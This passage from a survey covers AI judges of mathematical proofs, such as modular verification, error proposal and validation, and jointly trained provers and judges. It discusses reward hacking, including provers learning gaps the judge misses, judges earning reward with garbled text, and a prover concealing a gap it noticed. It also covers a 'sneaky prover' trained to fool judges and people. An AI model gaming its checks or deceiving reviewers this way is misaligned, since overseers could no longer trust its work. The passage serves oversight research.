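Splitting proofs into parts for checking also helped a model write better proofs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it simply answered the problems. It scored 17 when it could revise its proofs after up to 12 readings of the whole text, and 22 when the checks moved from the whole proof to smaller and smaller parts. The last method used about a quarter fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than the repeated whole-text readings.

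### Rewriting a proof into modules

Cutting a proof every few lines can separate a claim from the assumption it needs. With Pseudo-Formalization, which Barkallah and colleagues introduced in May 2026, a language model first rewrites the proof as pieces that follow the structure of the argument. Each piece, called a module, has premises, a conclusion and a proof, all in ordinary mathematical prose.

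A dependency graph has an arrow from module A to module B whenever the proof of A uses the conclusion of B. The judge checks A assuming B is true, and checks B separately.

This works only if the graph has no cycles. Suppose the proof of Lemma 1 uses Lemma 2, and the proof of Lemma 2 uses Lemma 1. Both proofs would pass, because each lemma follows from the other, but nothing would show that either lemma is true. In a graph without cycles, some modules rely on no others, and the rest build on those.

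The rewrite also records which assumptions each module inherits. If a section begins "let S be a vector space", every lemma in that section can use S without defining it again. A module can inherit directly from only one parent, so it can't pick up conflicting assumptions from two places.

The full method, Pseudo-Formalization with Block Verification, has four steps:

1. **Translation.** A model rewrites the proof as a theorem with propositions and lemmas. Its instructions forbid it to repair anything. Further calls compare the modules with the original and send back any that differ. After three attempts, the method goes ahead even if differences remain.
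2. **Block verification.** A separate call checks each module. The judge sees its premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of the modules it relies on, and either accepts it or describes an error.
3. **Calibration.** Another call compares all the reported errors with the original proof. It discards typos, harmless omissions and mistakes that only the rewrite introduced, and then gives a verdict.
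4. **Repetition.** The whole process runs k times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

A solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows why this can help. The solution proved that a certain set S of numbers can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma treated that result as meaning that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. In the rewritten proof, the earlier result appeared beside the argument that misused it, and the judge caught the mistake.

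Barkallah and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much the judge has to read. Suppose a proof has n modules, no module's premises, conclusion or proof is longer than L characters, and assumptions are nested at most D levels deep. Then a model of fixed size can carry out block verification with a number of calls proportional to n, each needing a context of at most

c × L × (L + D + 1)

where c is a constant that depends on the checking procedure. The number of modules doesn't appear in this bound, so a proof with 1,000 modules takes more calls than one with ten, but not longer ones. If the judge reads the whole proof at once, its input grows in proportion to n.

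The theorem limits the amount of reading but does not guarantee that the verdicts are right. It also assumes that a faithful rewrite into short modules already exists, and producing one can be hard. Each call stays short, but the number of verdicts grows with the proof. If a judge wrongly objects to 2 percent of sound modules, independently, a valid proof with 10 modules has an 18 percent chance of drawing at least one false objection. With 100 modules, the chance is 87 percent. The calibration step has to remove these objections without dismissing real errors.

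### How much the rewriting helps

On the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared their method, Pseudo-Formalization, with a plain judge that labeled every step in one call. Both used only GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, each method had found around 90 percent of the faulty steps, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28 percent fewer steps per proof.

They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Dropping the comparison with the original made the results only slightly worse and cut the cost by about a quarter. When the judge read the whole rewritten proof in a single call instead of checking modules separately, it still did better than the plain judge did on the original, so the rewriting itself helps. Without calibration, the method did worse than the plain judge.

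Splitting a proof without rewriting it did poorly. In one version, a separate call judged each original step with the whole solution in view. This version needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many faulty steps as the plain judge found in one call, although it raised fewer false alarms. In the worst version, the judge was given each step with only the problem statement, so it could not check whether the step relied on an earlier mistake.

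Research papers were much harder to check. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later corrected a specific result, and gave the judges the uncorrected versions, which contained 109 known errors. Some errors did not affect the paper's main result, but one author acknowledged that a faulty lemma did, and that it is now unknown whether the main result is true. Pseudo-Formalization found more of the known errors than the plain judge, but both missed roughly 40 percent after eight runs. Both also reported several other errors per paper. Some of these may be real, because the known errors include only those that the authors disclosed.

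The referee reports from the second round of First Proof, the challenge built on unpublished research questions, allowed a more detailed test because they describe what is wrong as well as where. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 submissions on which the referees agreed. Thirteen were flawed, with 24 distinct errors in total. In a single run with GPT-5.5, their method found 66 percent of the errors and the plain judge found 54 percent. Of the objections raised, 77 percent of the method's and 76 percent of the judge's matched one of the 24 errors. Further runs raised the method's share of errors found to 71 percent and barely changed the judge's. The gap in the first run was only about three errors, so the test supports the method but leaves the size of its advantage uncertain.

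### Naming an error before judging it

To find an error in a long proof, a reader has to search all of it. If someone claims that line 40 is wrong and explains why, the reader only has to decide whether the claim is justified. Nie and colleagues used this difference to design OSVerify, which they published in October 2026. One model, the proposer, looks for errors, and another, the validator, tests each error the proposer reports.

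The proposer examines the proof at several levels of detail, starting with the whole. A model then splits the proof in two at a natural boundary and can split each part again, giving up to seven overlapping pieces in the standard setting. For each piece, the proposer lists possible errors and explains why each might invalidate the proof. It always sees the full proof, because judging a piece alone can produce objections that the surrounding text resolves. OSVerify therefore narrows the question rather than shortening the input as block verification does.

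The validator receives the problem, the proof and one alleged error, and labels the error "not real", "minor" or "substantial". It does this 16 times for each error. Let p(e) be the share of those answers that call error e substantial. The proof's score is the largest p(e) among all its alleged errors:

s = max p(e)

OSVerify rejects the proof if s reaches a chosen threshold t, and a proof with no alleged errors passes. As with pessimistic voting, one error is enough for rejection, but the validator has to confirm it repeatedly. During training, DeepSeek's meta-verifier similarly checks whether a judge's objections are real.

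A higher threshold accepts more valid proofs but also more invalid ones. Nie and colleagues choose the threshold that rejects the most invalid proofs while keeping the false rejection rate under a limit, such as 5 percent. They assume experts will read whatever passes, so rejecting a rare valid proof is a worse mistake than accepting an invalid one.

One experiment tested whether a named error is easier to judge than a whole proof. It used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak open model, on 94 solutions to First Proof problems. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model scored 0.68 on whole proofs and 0.90 on named errors. These scores aren't exactly comparable, because humans labeled which proofs were valid, while another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, determined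 which alleged errors were substantial. The higher score also leaves out any error the proposer failed to name.

Results for complete proofs include those missed errors. The table gives false acceptance rates when each method may reject at most 5 percent of valid proofs. In the voting column, the judge reads the whole proof 16 times, and the method rejects it if enough verdicts are negative.

| Judge | Proofs | Voting on whole proofs | OSVerify |
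|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam competition | 61.6% | 29.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 30.8% | 15.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | First Proof | 64.1% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Putnam competition | 41.9% | 17.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | First Proof | 57.4% | 40.0% |

More computation alone doesn't explain the gain. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes by gpt-oss-120b from 16 to 64, the model still rejected only about 40 percent of the invalid Putnam proofs. Training the validator on examples of real and spurious errors helped more, cutting false acceptance to 10.4 percent on the Putnam proofs and 37.7 percent on First Proof.

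Nie and colleagues deliberately chose judges too weak to solve many of these problems, so their test is close to the situation scalable oversight is meant to address. The results are encouraging for competition problems, but on research problems the weak judges passed about four in ten invalid proofs even with OSVerify. If only 1 percent of the proofs were valid, a human reviewer using gpt-oss-120b would have to read about 45 accepted proofs to find each valid one, compared with 68 under voting.

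The thresholds used for the table were set on the same proofs that the methods were tested on, which makes both methods look better. In a fairer trial, Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting, with its threshold set the same way, rejected none of either. The valid Putnam proofs were official solutions and the invalid ones came from AI models, so differences in style could also have made them easier to tell apart. Hard2Verify avoids this problem because AI models wrote all of its solutions, and there the improvement for GPT-5-mini was under three percentage points.

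The validator can also check errors that another method reports. With gpt-oss-120b on Hard2Verify, adding the validator to Pseudo-Formalization lowered the false acceptance rate from 10.4 to 5.6 percent at the same 5 percent limit. The two methods seem complementary, with Pseudo-Formalization making errors easier to find and the validator filtering out bad objections.

### Errors in papers with correct conclusions

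Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify with stronger, commercial models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after revision.

OSVerify found a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory question that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers and 12 rounds of review with other AI models had missed the mistake. OSVerify also checked proofs from an AI system working on relative Langlands duality, a program that connects several areas of number theory and geometry. It accepted proofs of three open statements in that program, and experts later confirmed them.

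These cases show that the method can find errors that matter to specialists, but they do not establish its error rates. Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in the 11 preprints, so the number that OSVerify missed is unknown. For papers like these, a list of errors to repair is more useful than a yes-or-no verdict. A strict judge would have been right to reject all 11 as written, but a reader would have been wrong to conclude from any of those rejections that the theorems were false.

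### When nobody names the error

The validator can't reject a proof for an error that the proposer never raised. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b had already reached this limit, and training its validator brought no improvement. Splitting proofs beyond the second level also helped little.

Omissions are especially easy to miss. Suppose a proof about whole numbers handles the positive and negative numbers correctly but omits zero. Every paragraph is sound, and the error appears only when the judge compares the paragraphs with the theorem. OSVerify therefore has the proposer check, when reading the whole proof, whether it answers the question. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues added a similar check that each submission proved the assigned statement.

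*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, June 2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that a step doesn't pass just because the judge finds no error in it. The judge must write the step out in more detail, listing the statements taken from the proof itself, any theorems taken from outside it, and the routine reasoning that leads from these to the claim. Every outside theorem needs either a proof or a precise source.

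All steps start as "open". A step becomes "verified" once the detailed version is complete, and "flawed" if the judge can point to a specific mistake, which it then reexamines. The proof passes only if every step is verified. If five rounds in a row bring no progress, the judge rejects the proof even though it has found no definite error, so a gap that nobody can fill counts against the proof.

Sun tested this on 21 First Proof solutions, 10 of them invalid. His judge rejected all 10, while GPT-5.4 reading whole proofs accepted between two and three of them on average. But Sun's judge also rejected 3 of the 11 valid proofs. A simpler judge that went through the text sentence by sentence accepted one invalid proof and rejected two valid ones, so the two judges each got 18 of the 21 right. Rejecting all 10 invalid proofs is weak evidence of reliability, since a judge that accepts a quarter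 of all invalid proofs would still reject all 10 about 6 percent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted all 21 correctly when simply asked to find flaws, though Sun suspects that it had seen discussions of these problems during training.

The three valid proofs failed because of conventions that specialists leave unstated. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semidefinite. The definition allows zeros there, so the judge objected, but people who work with such matrices usually take the entries to be positive. In the third, experts assumed a certain group was linear, meaning its elements can be written as matrices, because that is standard in the field. The judge accepted this proof when Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

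Splitting a proof into smaller pieces doesn't solve this, because the missing assumption isn't in any of them. Someone has to supply it, and a judge that supplies assumptions too readily will also accept proofs with real gaps.

### Checking the pieces by fixed rules

If the pieces are small enough, a proof checker such as Lean can do some of the judging. It is difficult to ensure that Lean checks the step the author wrote. Suppose a proof argues from a to b and from b to c. A program that uses Lean to prove c directly from a may succeed even if both steps are wrong. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks each step into small transitions, translates the suspicious ones into Lean separately, and uses Lean's result only if the translation is faithful enough.

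A language model scores each translation from 0 to 1 on how well it preserves the premises (P), the conclusion (C) and the overall meaning (H), and the method combines the scores as

faithfulness = √(P × C) × H

A translation that completely loses any of these scores zero. If Lean then proves the statement, that counts in favor of the step, and a proof of its negation counts against it. If Lean proves neither, the result is inconclusive, since a true statement can be hard to prove.

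Wang and colleagues tested this on proofs of 350 olympiad problems, where the task was to identify the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-5.4 succeeded 72.3 percent of the time on its own and 81.4 percent with FaithSieve. Without the faithfulness test its score fell to 70.9 percent, so using Lean's results indiscriminately was no better than not using Lean. Without the small transitions it fell to 60.9 percent. The method helped Qwen3.5-9B, a small, weaker open model, even more, raising its score from 53.7 to 74.0 percent, slightly above GPT-5.4 on its own. FaithSieve's result is still less certain than a Lean proof, because a language model decides which translations to trust and Lean checks only some of the steps.

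Translation would be easier if provers wrote proofs that a program could read directly. *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a prover writes in a restricted form of mathematical English, using a fixed set of sentence patterns such as "Let…", "Assume…" and "Then…". For example, to show that the sum of 2k + 3 for k from 0 to n − 1 equals (n + 1)² − 1, the prover can state that both sides equal n² + 2n and conclude that they are equal. A rule-based program, not a language model, fills in the routine reasoning behind each claim. It rejects expressions that might be undefined, such as 1/x where x could be zero. If a step fails, the program shows where it is in the text so the prover can revise it.

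Visored checks proofs itself, but it can also export an accepted proof to Lean. Lean's kernel, the small part of its software that has to be trusted, can then check the proof again. This guards against mistakes in Visored's rules, and people can still read the original English.

A language model working with Visored produced accepted proofs for 222 of 244 problems in a standard collection of school and competition mathematics, including only 7 of the 20 from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Zhai and colleagues added missing rules as they went, so the 91 percent success rate measures what the system can express and does not predict how it would do on new problems. The system covers only elementary mathematics, and the exported Lean proofs were typically about 250 times as long as handwritten ones. Zhai and colleagues have since stopped work on this prototype and are building a successor.

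## Training provers and judges together

In most of the tests described so far, the prover had never trained on the judge's verdicts. Developers now also use such verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. The prover writes several proofs for each problem, the judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the prover to write more proofs like the high-scoring ones. Much of what the prover learns this way is better mathematics, but it can also learn to make mistakes that the judge doesn't notice, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

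### Why error rates change during training

Suppose a prover writes 100 proofs. Five are valid, 80 contain errors that the judge catches, and 15 have a particular kind of gap that the judge always misses. The judge accepts 15 of the 95 invalid proofs, so its false acceptance rate is about 16 percent.

Training makes the 20 accepted proofs more likely and the other 80 less likely. If the two accepted kinds grow in proportion and the rest disappear, 25 of the next 100 proofs will be valid and 75 will have the gap. The prover will then solve five times as many problems as before. But the same unchanged judge will accept every proof, so its false acceptance rate will have risen from 16 to 100 percent.

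*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes an experiment in which a program has the correct answer, but the reward comes from a cruder check of only the last part of the answer. Correct answers always pass. Wrong answers that end correctly also pass, and the reward doesn't favor correct answers over them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) describe an experiment in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* in which they trained a prover on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for a high score from a judge. They continued each round until fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were correct, then added its solutions, correctly labeled, to the judge's training data and started again. The prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall that far in later rounds, and with some later judges it stayed at 20 percent or above for the full 8,000 training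 steps. Retraining the judge on the prover's latest mistakes therefore helps, provided someone can label them.

### DeepSeek's judge and meta-verifier

DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, is the best-documented system that trains a judge and a prover in turn. Shao and colleagues started with 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. The experts gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

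The judge sees the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It lists any errors it finds and gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the judge's reward is

format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where "format" is 1 if the response has the required form and 0 otherwise. A judge that gives 0.5 to a worthless proof gets half the reward, and one that gives it 1 gets nothing.

This reward does not depend on the list of errors. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score it 0. A judge that also gives 0, but lists only a nonexistent error in a correct paragraph, still gets the full reward.

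Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the judge's analyses as well, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier. This model checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. The judge's reward then became

format × score × meta

where "score" is the term 1 − |s′ − s| from before and "meta" is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms multiply, a baseless analysis earns nothing even if its score is right.

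The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training. The meta-verifier assigned those grades, so some of the gain may reflect what it tends to grade highly. The judge's objections became more believable, but its scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before.

### Rewarding the prover for admitting errors

The prover starts from the trained judge's weights. It writes a proof, followed by an assessment of that proof in the judge's format. Let s be the judge's score for the proof, s′ the prover's own score, and m the quality of the self-assessment. The prover's reward is

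format × [0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m]

A prover may find a fatal gap in its proof that it can't repair. If it claims the proof is perfect and the judge gives the proof 0, both terms of the reward are zero and the prover earns nothing. If it describes the gap accurately and scores itself 0, it earns 0.24. The table shows the other main cases, with the format correct and m at its maximum of 1.

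| Judge's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting an error always brings a higher reward here than hiding it, and repairing it brings the highest. These incentives depend on s, the judge's score, which may be wrong. Suppose the prover has noticed a gap that the judge overlooks, so that s = 1. If the prover admits the gap and gives itself 0.5, its reward is at most 0.88, while if it claims a complete proof, it can receive the full 1. The prover's instructions include the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!", but the formula penalizes only errors the judge catches.

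### Labeling proofs without people

As the prover improves, its errors become harder to find, and the judge needs new labeled examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues first had the judge suggest errors for human experts to review. For the last two rounds they automated the whole procedure:

1. The judge analyzes each new proof several times.
2. The meta-verifier examines every analysis that reports an error, also several times. The analysis counts as confirmed if most of these examinations support it.
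3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If none of the analyses contains a confirmed error, the label is 1. The procedure sets aside proofs that fit neither case.

As with voting, more readings don't help if the judge never detects a certain gap. The proof then gets a label of 1, which trains the next judge to accept that gap too.

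The prover and judge are more likely to share mistakes because they inherit weights from each other. Each prover starts from the judge's weights, and from the second round on, each judge starts from a model trained on both tasks. If both inherit an error about a theorem, the prover may misuse the theorem and the judge may accept the proof. Shao and colleagues give no figure for how often the automatic labels matched expert judgment.

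### Who graded the results

DeepSeekMath-V2's results are impressive, though the evidence behind them varies in strength.

| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| 91 in-house problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields | Its own judge |
| 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | Scores rose as the prover revised its proofs | Its own judge |
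| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, plus partial credit | Experts |
| Putnam competition 2024 | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Gemini Deep Think on the easier half | DeepSeek's experts |

The first two results are circular because the prover was trained to score well with a judge, and a judge from the same training process graded both the prover and GPT-5. This gives the prover an advantage over GPT-5.

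The contest results are much better evidence, although the official graders took no part. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Its proofs had passed all 64 checks on the problems that the experts counted as fully solved, and on the others it usually identified the real flaws in its own work. A prover that had mainly learned to fool its judge would not have done so well with the experts. However, the contests had only 24 problems in total, and the results are only weak evidence of how the system would do on research proofs.

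Official graders assessed a later system trained with a similar reward. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, using DeepSeek's reward for proofs without the self-assessment term. Their system entered the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. The four proofs it submitted that had passed all 16 checks by its judges received full marks. No proof had passed for problems 3 and 6, so it submitted its best attempts, which received one point each.

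The judges therefore made no false acceptances in the contest, but they were slightly too generous to the failed attempts at problems 3 and 6, and their scores implied a total of about 32 points. Moshkov and colleagues later had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 grade the proofs. Together, these models also gave too much credit on those two problems and arrived at about 32. Two points on two problems is a small discrepancy, but models from other developers are supposed to catch such mistakes, and these models made the same ones.

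Moshkov and colleagues also used this jury to test their judges on 300 practice proofs. They compared the general release of Nemotron with two versions trained further, one by imitating examples and the other by reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Checks it must pass | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
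| Imitation version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The system used the fourth rule, which rejects most of the valid proofs. That is tolerable during a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for revision, while a wrongly accepted proof ends the search. The proofs in this test were unusually hard to classify, so the rates would differ on ordinary ones.

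Even the strictest rule accepted a proof that the jury scored 0. The proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its conclusion. Each of the three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in all eight of its readings, so a rule requiring full marks in all 24 would also have accepted it.

Other results are harder to interpret because the grader is closely related to the system's training or search method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), for example, describes a smaller NVIDIA model that uses DeepSeek's search procedure, with a DeepSeek model grading its proofs on IMO-ProofBench. Using a DeepSeek grader makes the results easier to reproduce but the grading less independent.

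### Training a judge with fewer expert labels

Expert labels are the expensive part of training a judge. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in February as *Proof-RM*) replaced most of them with agreement among models. The researchers had several models write proofs for competition problems in different ways. One way was to remove key steps from a correct proof and have a model fill them in, which often produced subtle errors.

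Three models then gave five verdicts on each proof, and Yang and colleagues kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. They sorted these into 30 groups by problem source, writing method and model, and people checked a sample from each group. In the 18 groups that passed, the models' verdicts matched those of the human graders 94.3 percent of the time on average. Adding human-written solutions and some deliberately bad proofs brought the training set to 20,904 examples. The checking took people less than 100 hours, while labeling everything by hand would have taken an estimated 1,200 hours or more.

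The unanimity rule makes the labels more reliable but also removes the difficult cases that the models disagree on. If all three models miss the same error, only the human sample can reveal it.

The judges also learned to exploit their reward. Yang and colleagues rewarded the judges for correct verdicts regardless of their reasoning, so a random guess earned the reward half the time. Early in training, the judges tended to accept proofs with little analysis, and the usual way of weighting short responses reinforced this. Judges sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text that happened to end in the right verdict. Once such text had earned rewards, training could break down within 5 to 10 steps. The researchers changed the weighting and added a second model that withheld the reward from garbled responses.

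On 238 proofs graded by people, the largest judge's accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.4 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for GPT-5-mini. The smallest judge improved from 71.6 to 76.8 percent but accepted about 43 percent of the invalid proofs. A prover trained against it could be rewarded for nearly half of its invalid proofs even before it learned which errors the judge misses. Yang and colleagues used their judge to choose among finished proofs and left training a prover with it to future work.

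Higher accuracy may not mean that a judge follows the mathematics better. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a judge with reinforcement learning, it got better at judging proofs but not at picking out solutions with correct final answers. They suspect it had mainly learned to notice flaws in presentation.

### Provers that try to fool the judge

In the systems above, a prover may discover a judge's weaknesses by accident. A prover-verifier game trains the prover to search for them, so that the judge can learn from the results. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea for yes-or-no questions. The judge earns a reward for answering correctly, while the prover earns one for getting the judge to say "yes", whether or not that is correct.

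In one illustration, a judge must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and a prover can send it a location to check. If there is a plus sign, the prover's best move is to point to it. If there isn't, the prover points to the patch that looks most like one, and a well-trained judge looks there and answers "no". The judge doesn't need to trust the prover or search the whole image.

Anil and colleagues wanted two properties from such a game. Completeness means that some prover can always convince the judge when the answer is "yes". Soundness means that no prover can convince it when the answer is "no". They proved that the order of play matters. If the judge commits to a way of checking before it sees the question, and the prover then responds, every equilibrium of the game has both properties. (An equilibrium is a state in which neither player gains by changing its strategy.)

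If the prover commits first, the judge can adapt to it. Any informative message would help the judge recognize the "no" cases, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If both commit at the same time, they can get stuck with a judge that ignores the prover. The theorem assumes that players can find their best strategy, which training a neural network doesn't guarantee.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to written solutions, using models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school problems with known answers. One large model played both a helpful prover and a sneaky one, depending on its instructions. Training rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the judge scored highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that the judge scored highly. The judge was a much smaller model, typically with about a thousandth of the prover's training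 compute. In each round, the researchers trained a new judge on solutions from the earlier rounds, then trained the provers against it.

The sneaky prover's early solutions were often rambling nonsense, but by the fourth round it could write a clear solution with a single mistake. In one problem, two roommates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it calculated the cost of four gallons instead of three. The other steps were correct.

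Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small judge could check were also easier for people by having 75 contractors judge solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds for each one. When the researchers trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over successive rounds, and by the end they were as legible as those the model wrote before training.

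The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60 percent for the helpful prover and 80 percent for the other model. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The game also produced a model that was good at deceiving people. In a pilot study, contractors became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. Only ten people took part, and fatigue could have contributed because they saw the rounds in order over a month.

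The size of the judge mattered too. Training became unstable when the judge had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. A judge as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge similar to itself, though poorly chosen training settings might also explain the result. If they are right, this is a concern for systems like DeepSeek's, where the prover and judge develop from the same model.

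Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get correct answers, and the translator rewrites its solutions so that a small judge can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and it loses reward for making a wrong answer look unusually convincing. On grade-school problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time alone and 56.9 percent with the translator. A prover trained in the ordinary game was right only 22.3 percent of the time, perhaps partly because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

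Both versions of the game depend on an answer key to determine which solutions are wrong, and theorems don't have one. The translator's rule would not help either, because every translation of an attempted proof keeps the conclusion, even if it changes the argument completely. Extending these games to theorems would require expert labels or some other reliable test of validity.

### Telling proof from persuasion

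A prover's reward can rise whether it is learning to prove or to persuade, so developers need a measure that plays no part in the training. Moshkov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade the prover's work on 133 other problems during reinforcement learning, and its grades rose along with the reward. Falling grades alongside a rising reward would have been a clear warning, but agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence, as the 2026 olympiad showed.

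A prover can't change an answer key by writing persuasively. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a very small prover (4 billion parameters) against a judge that applied marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. The prover first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and was then trained by reinforcement learning.

| Test | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
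|---|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench (graded by Gemini 3 Pro) | 20.4% | 39.5% | 40.0% |
| ProofBench (graded by Gemini 3 Pro) | 19.5% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (final answers) | 55.8% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The last row is the best evidence that reinforcement learning improved the prover's mathematics. The prover wasn't trained on problems that required only a final answer, and a persuasive style would not have helped it match the answer key. The gain on ProofBench would be less convincing by itself, because Gemini 3 Pro both graded that test and wrote the marking schemes used in training.

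An experienced evaluator also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear sign of reward hacking. Gemini was occasionally a little too generous, and on one 2025 olympiad problem it gave far too much credit to a long calculation with an algebraic error and many gaps. Qu and colleagues don't think the calculation was a deliberate attempt to exploit the judge, since other models tried similar ones. But reward hacking doesn't have to be deliberate, because if the judge reliably overrates long calculations, training will produce more of them.

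Experts could look for such a pattern by grading accepted proofs from several stages of training. If they found more invalid proofs at later stages, especially ones with the same kind of gap, that would suggest the prover was exploiting the judge. Developers could also include some statements they know to be false. Any accepted proof of one is a false acceptance, which they can identify without reading the proof.

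A more demanding test is to freeze the judge and train a new prover to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues counted how many training steps such an attack needed. After the first round of the game, none of their three kinds of attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against judges with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Judges with a tenth of that compute remained vulnerable to two of them until the fifth round. The count is a rough estimate of how much training it takes to deceive a judge, though a cleverer attack might need less.

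Some developers instead base the reward on a formal proof checker, which persuasive prose does not affect. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that a model that writes its own formal specification can still cheat by making it so weak that it is easy to prove.

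## Debate and interactive proofs

A judge that only reads a finished proof has to find every flaw unaided. If it can also question the prover, it may need to read far less. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such questioning since the 1980s and have proved that a weak checker can sometimes test claims far beyond what it could check alone. Their guarantees are exact but depend on assumptions, some of which fit mathematical proofs badly.

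### Questioning a stronger prover

Suppose a color-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. To test this, she hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the colors differ, the friend answers correctly every time. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

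This exchange is an interactive proof, a conversation in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. Like the prover-verifier games in the previous section, it needs completeness and soundness, but soundness here allows a small chance of accepting a false claim. Soundness depends on the coin tosses being unpredictable, because a friend who could predict them would always know the right answer.

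In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with little computing time can, by questioning a prover, check any claim that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. By the PCP theorem, a prover can rewrite any formal proof so that a verifier who reads just three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing an error.

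Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that these results require an exact mathematical description of the task. The results do not hold in general when checking depends on what theorists call an oracle, here a source that nobody can write down as a program, such as an expert's judgment.

The classic results are of limited use for mathematics. A formal proof follows exact rules, but an ordinary proof checker can already check all of it with little compute. Judging whether a step in a written proof is valid takes an expert, and an overseer wants to save experts' time.

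### Narrowing a dispute to one step

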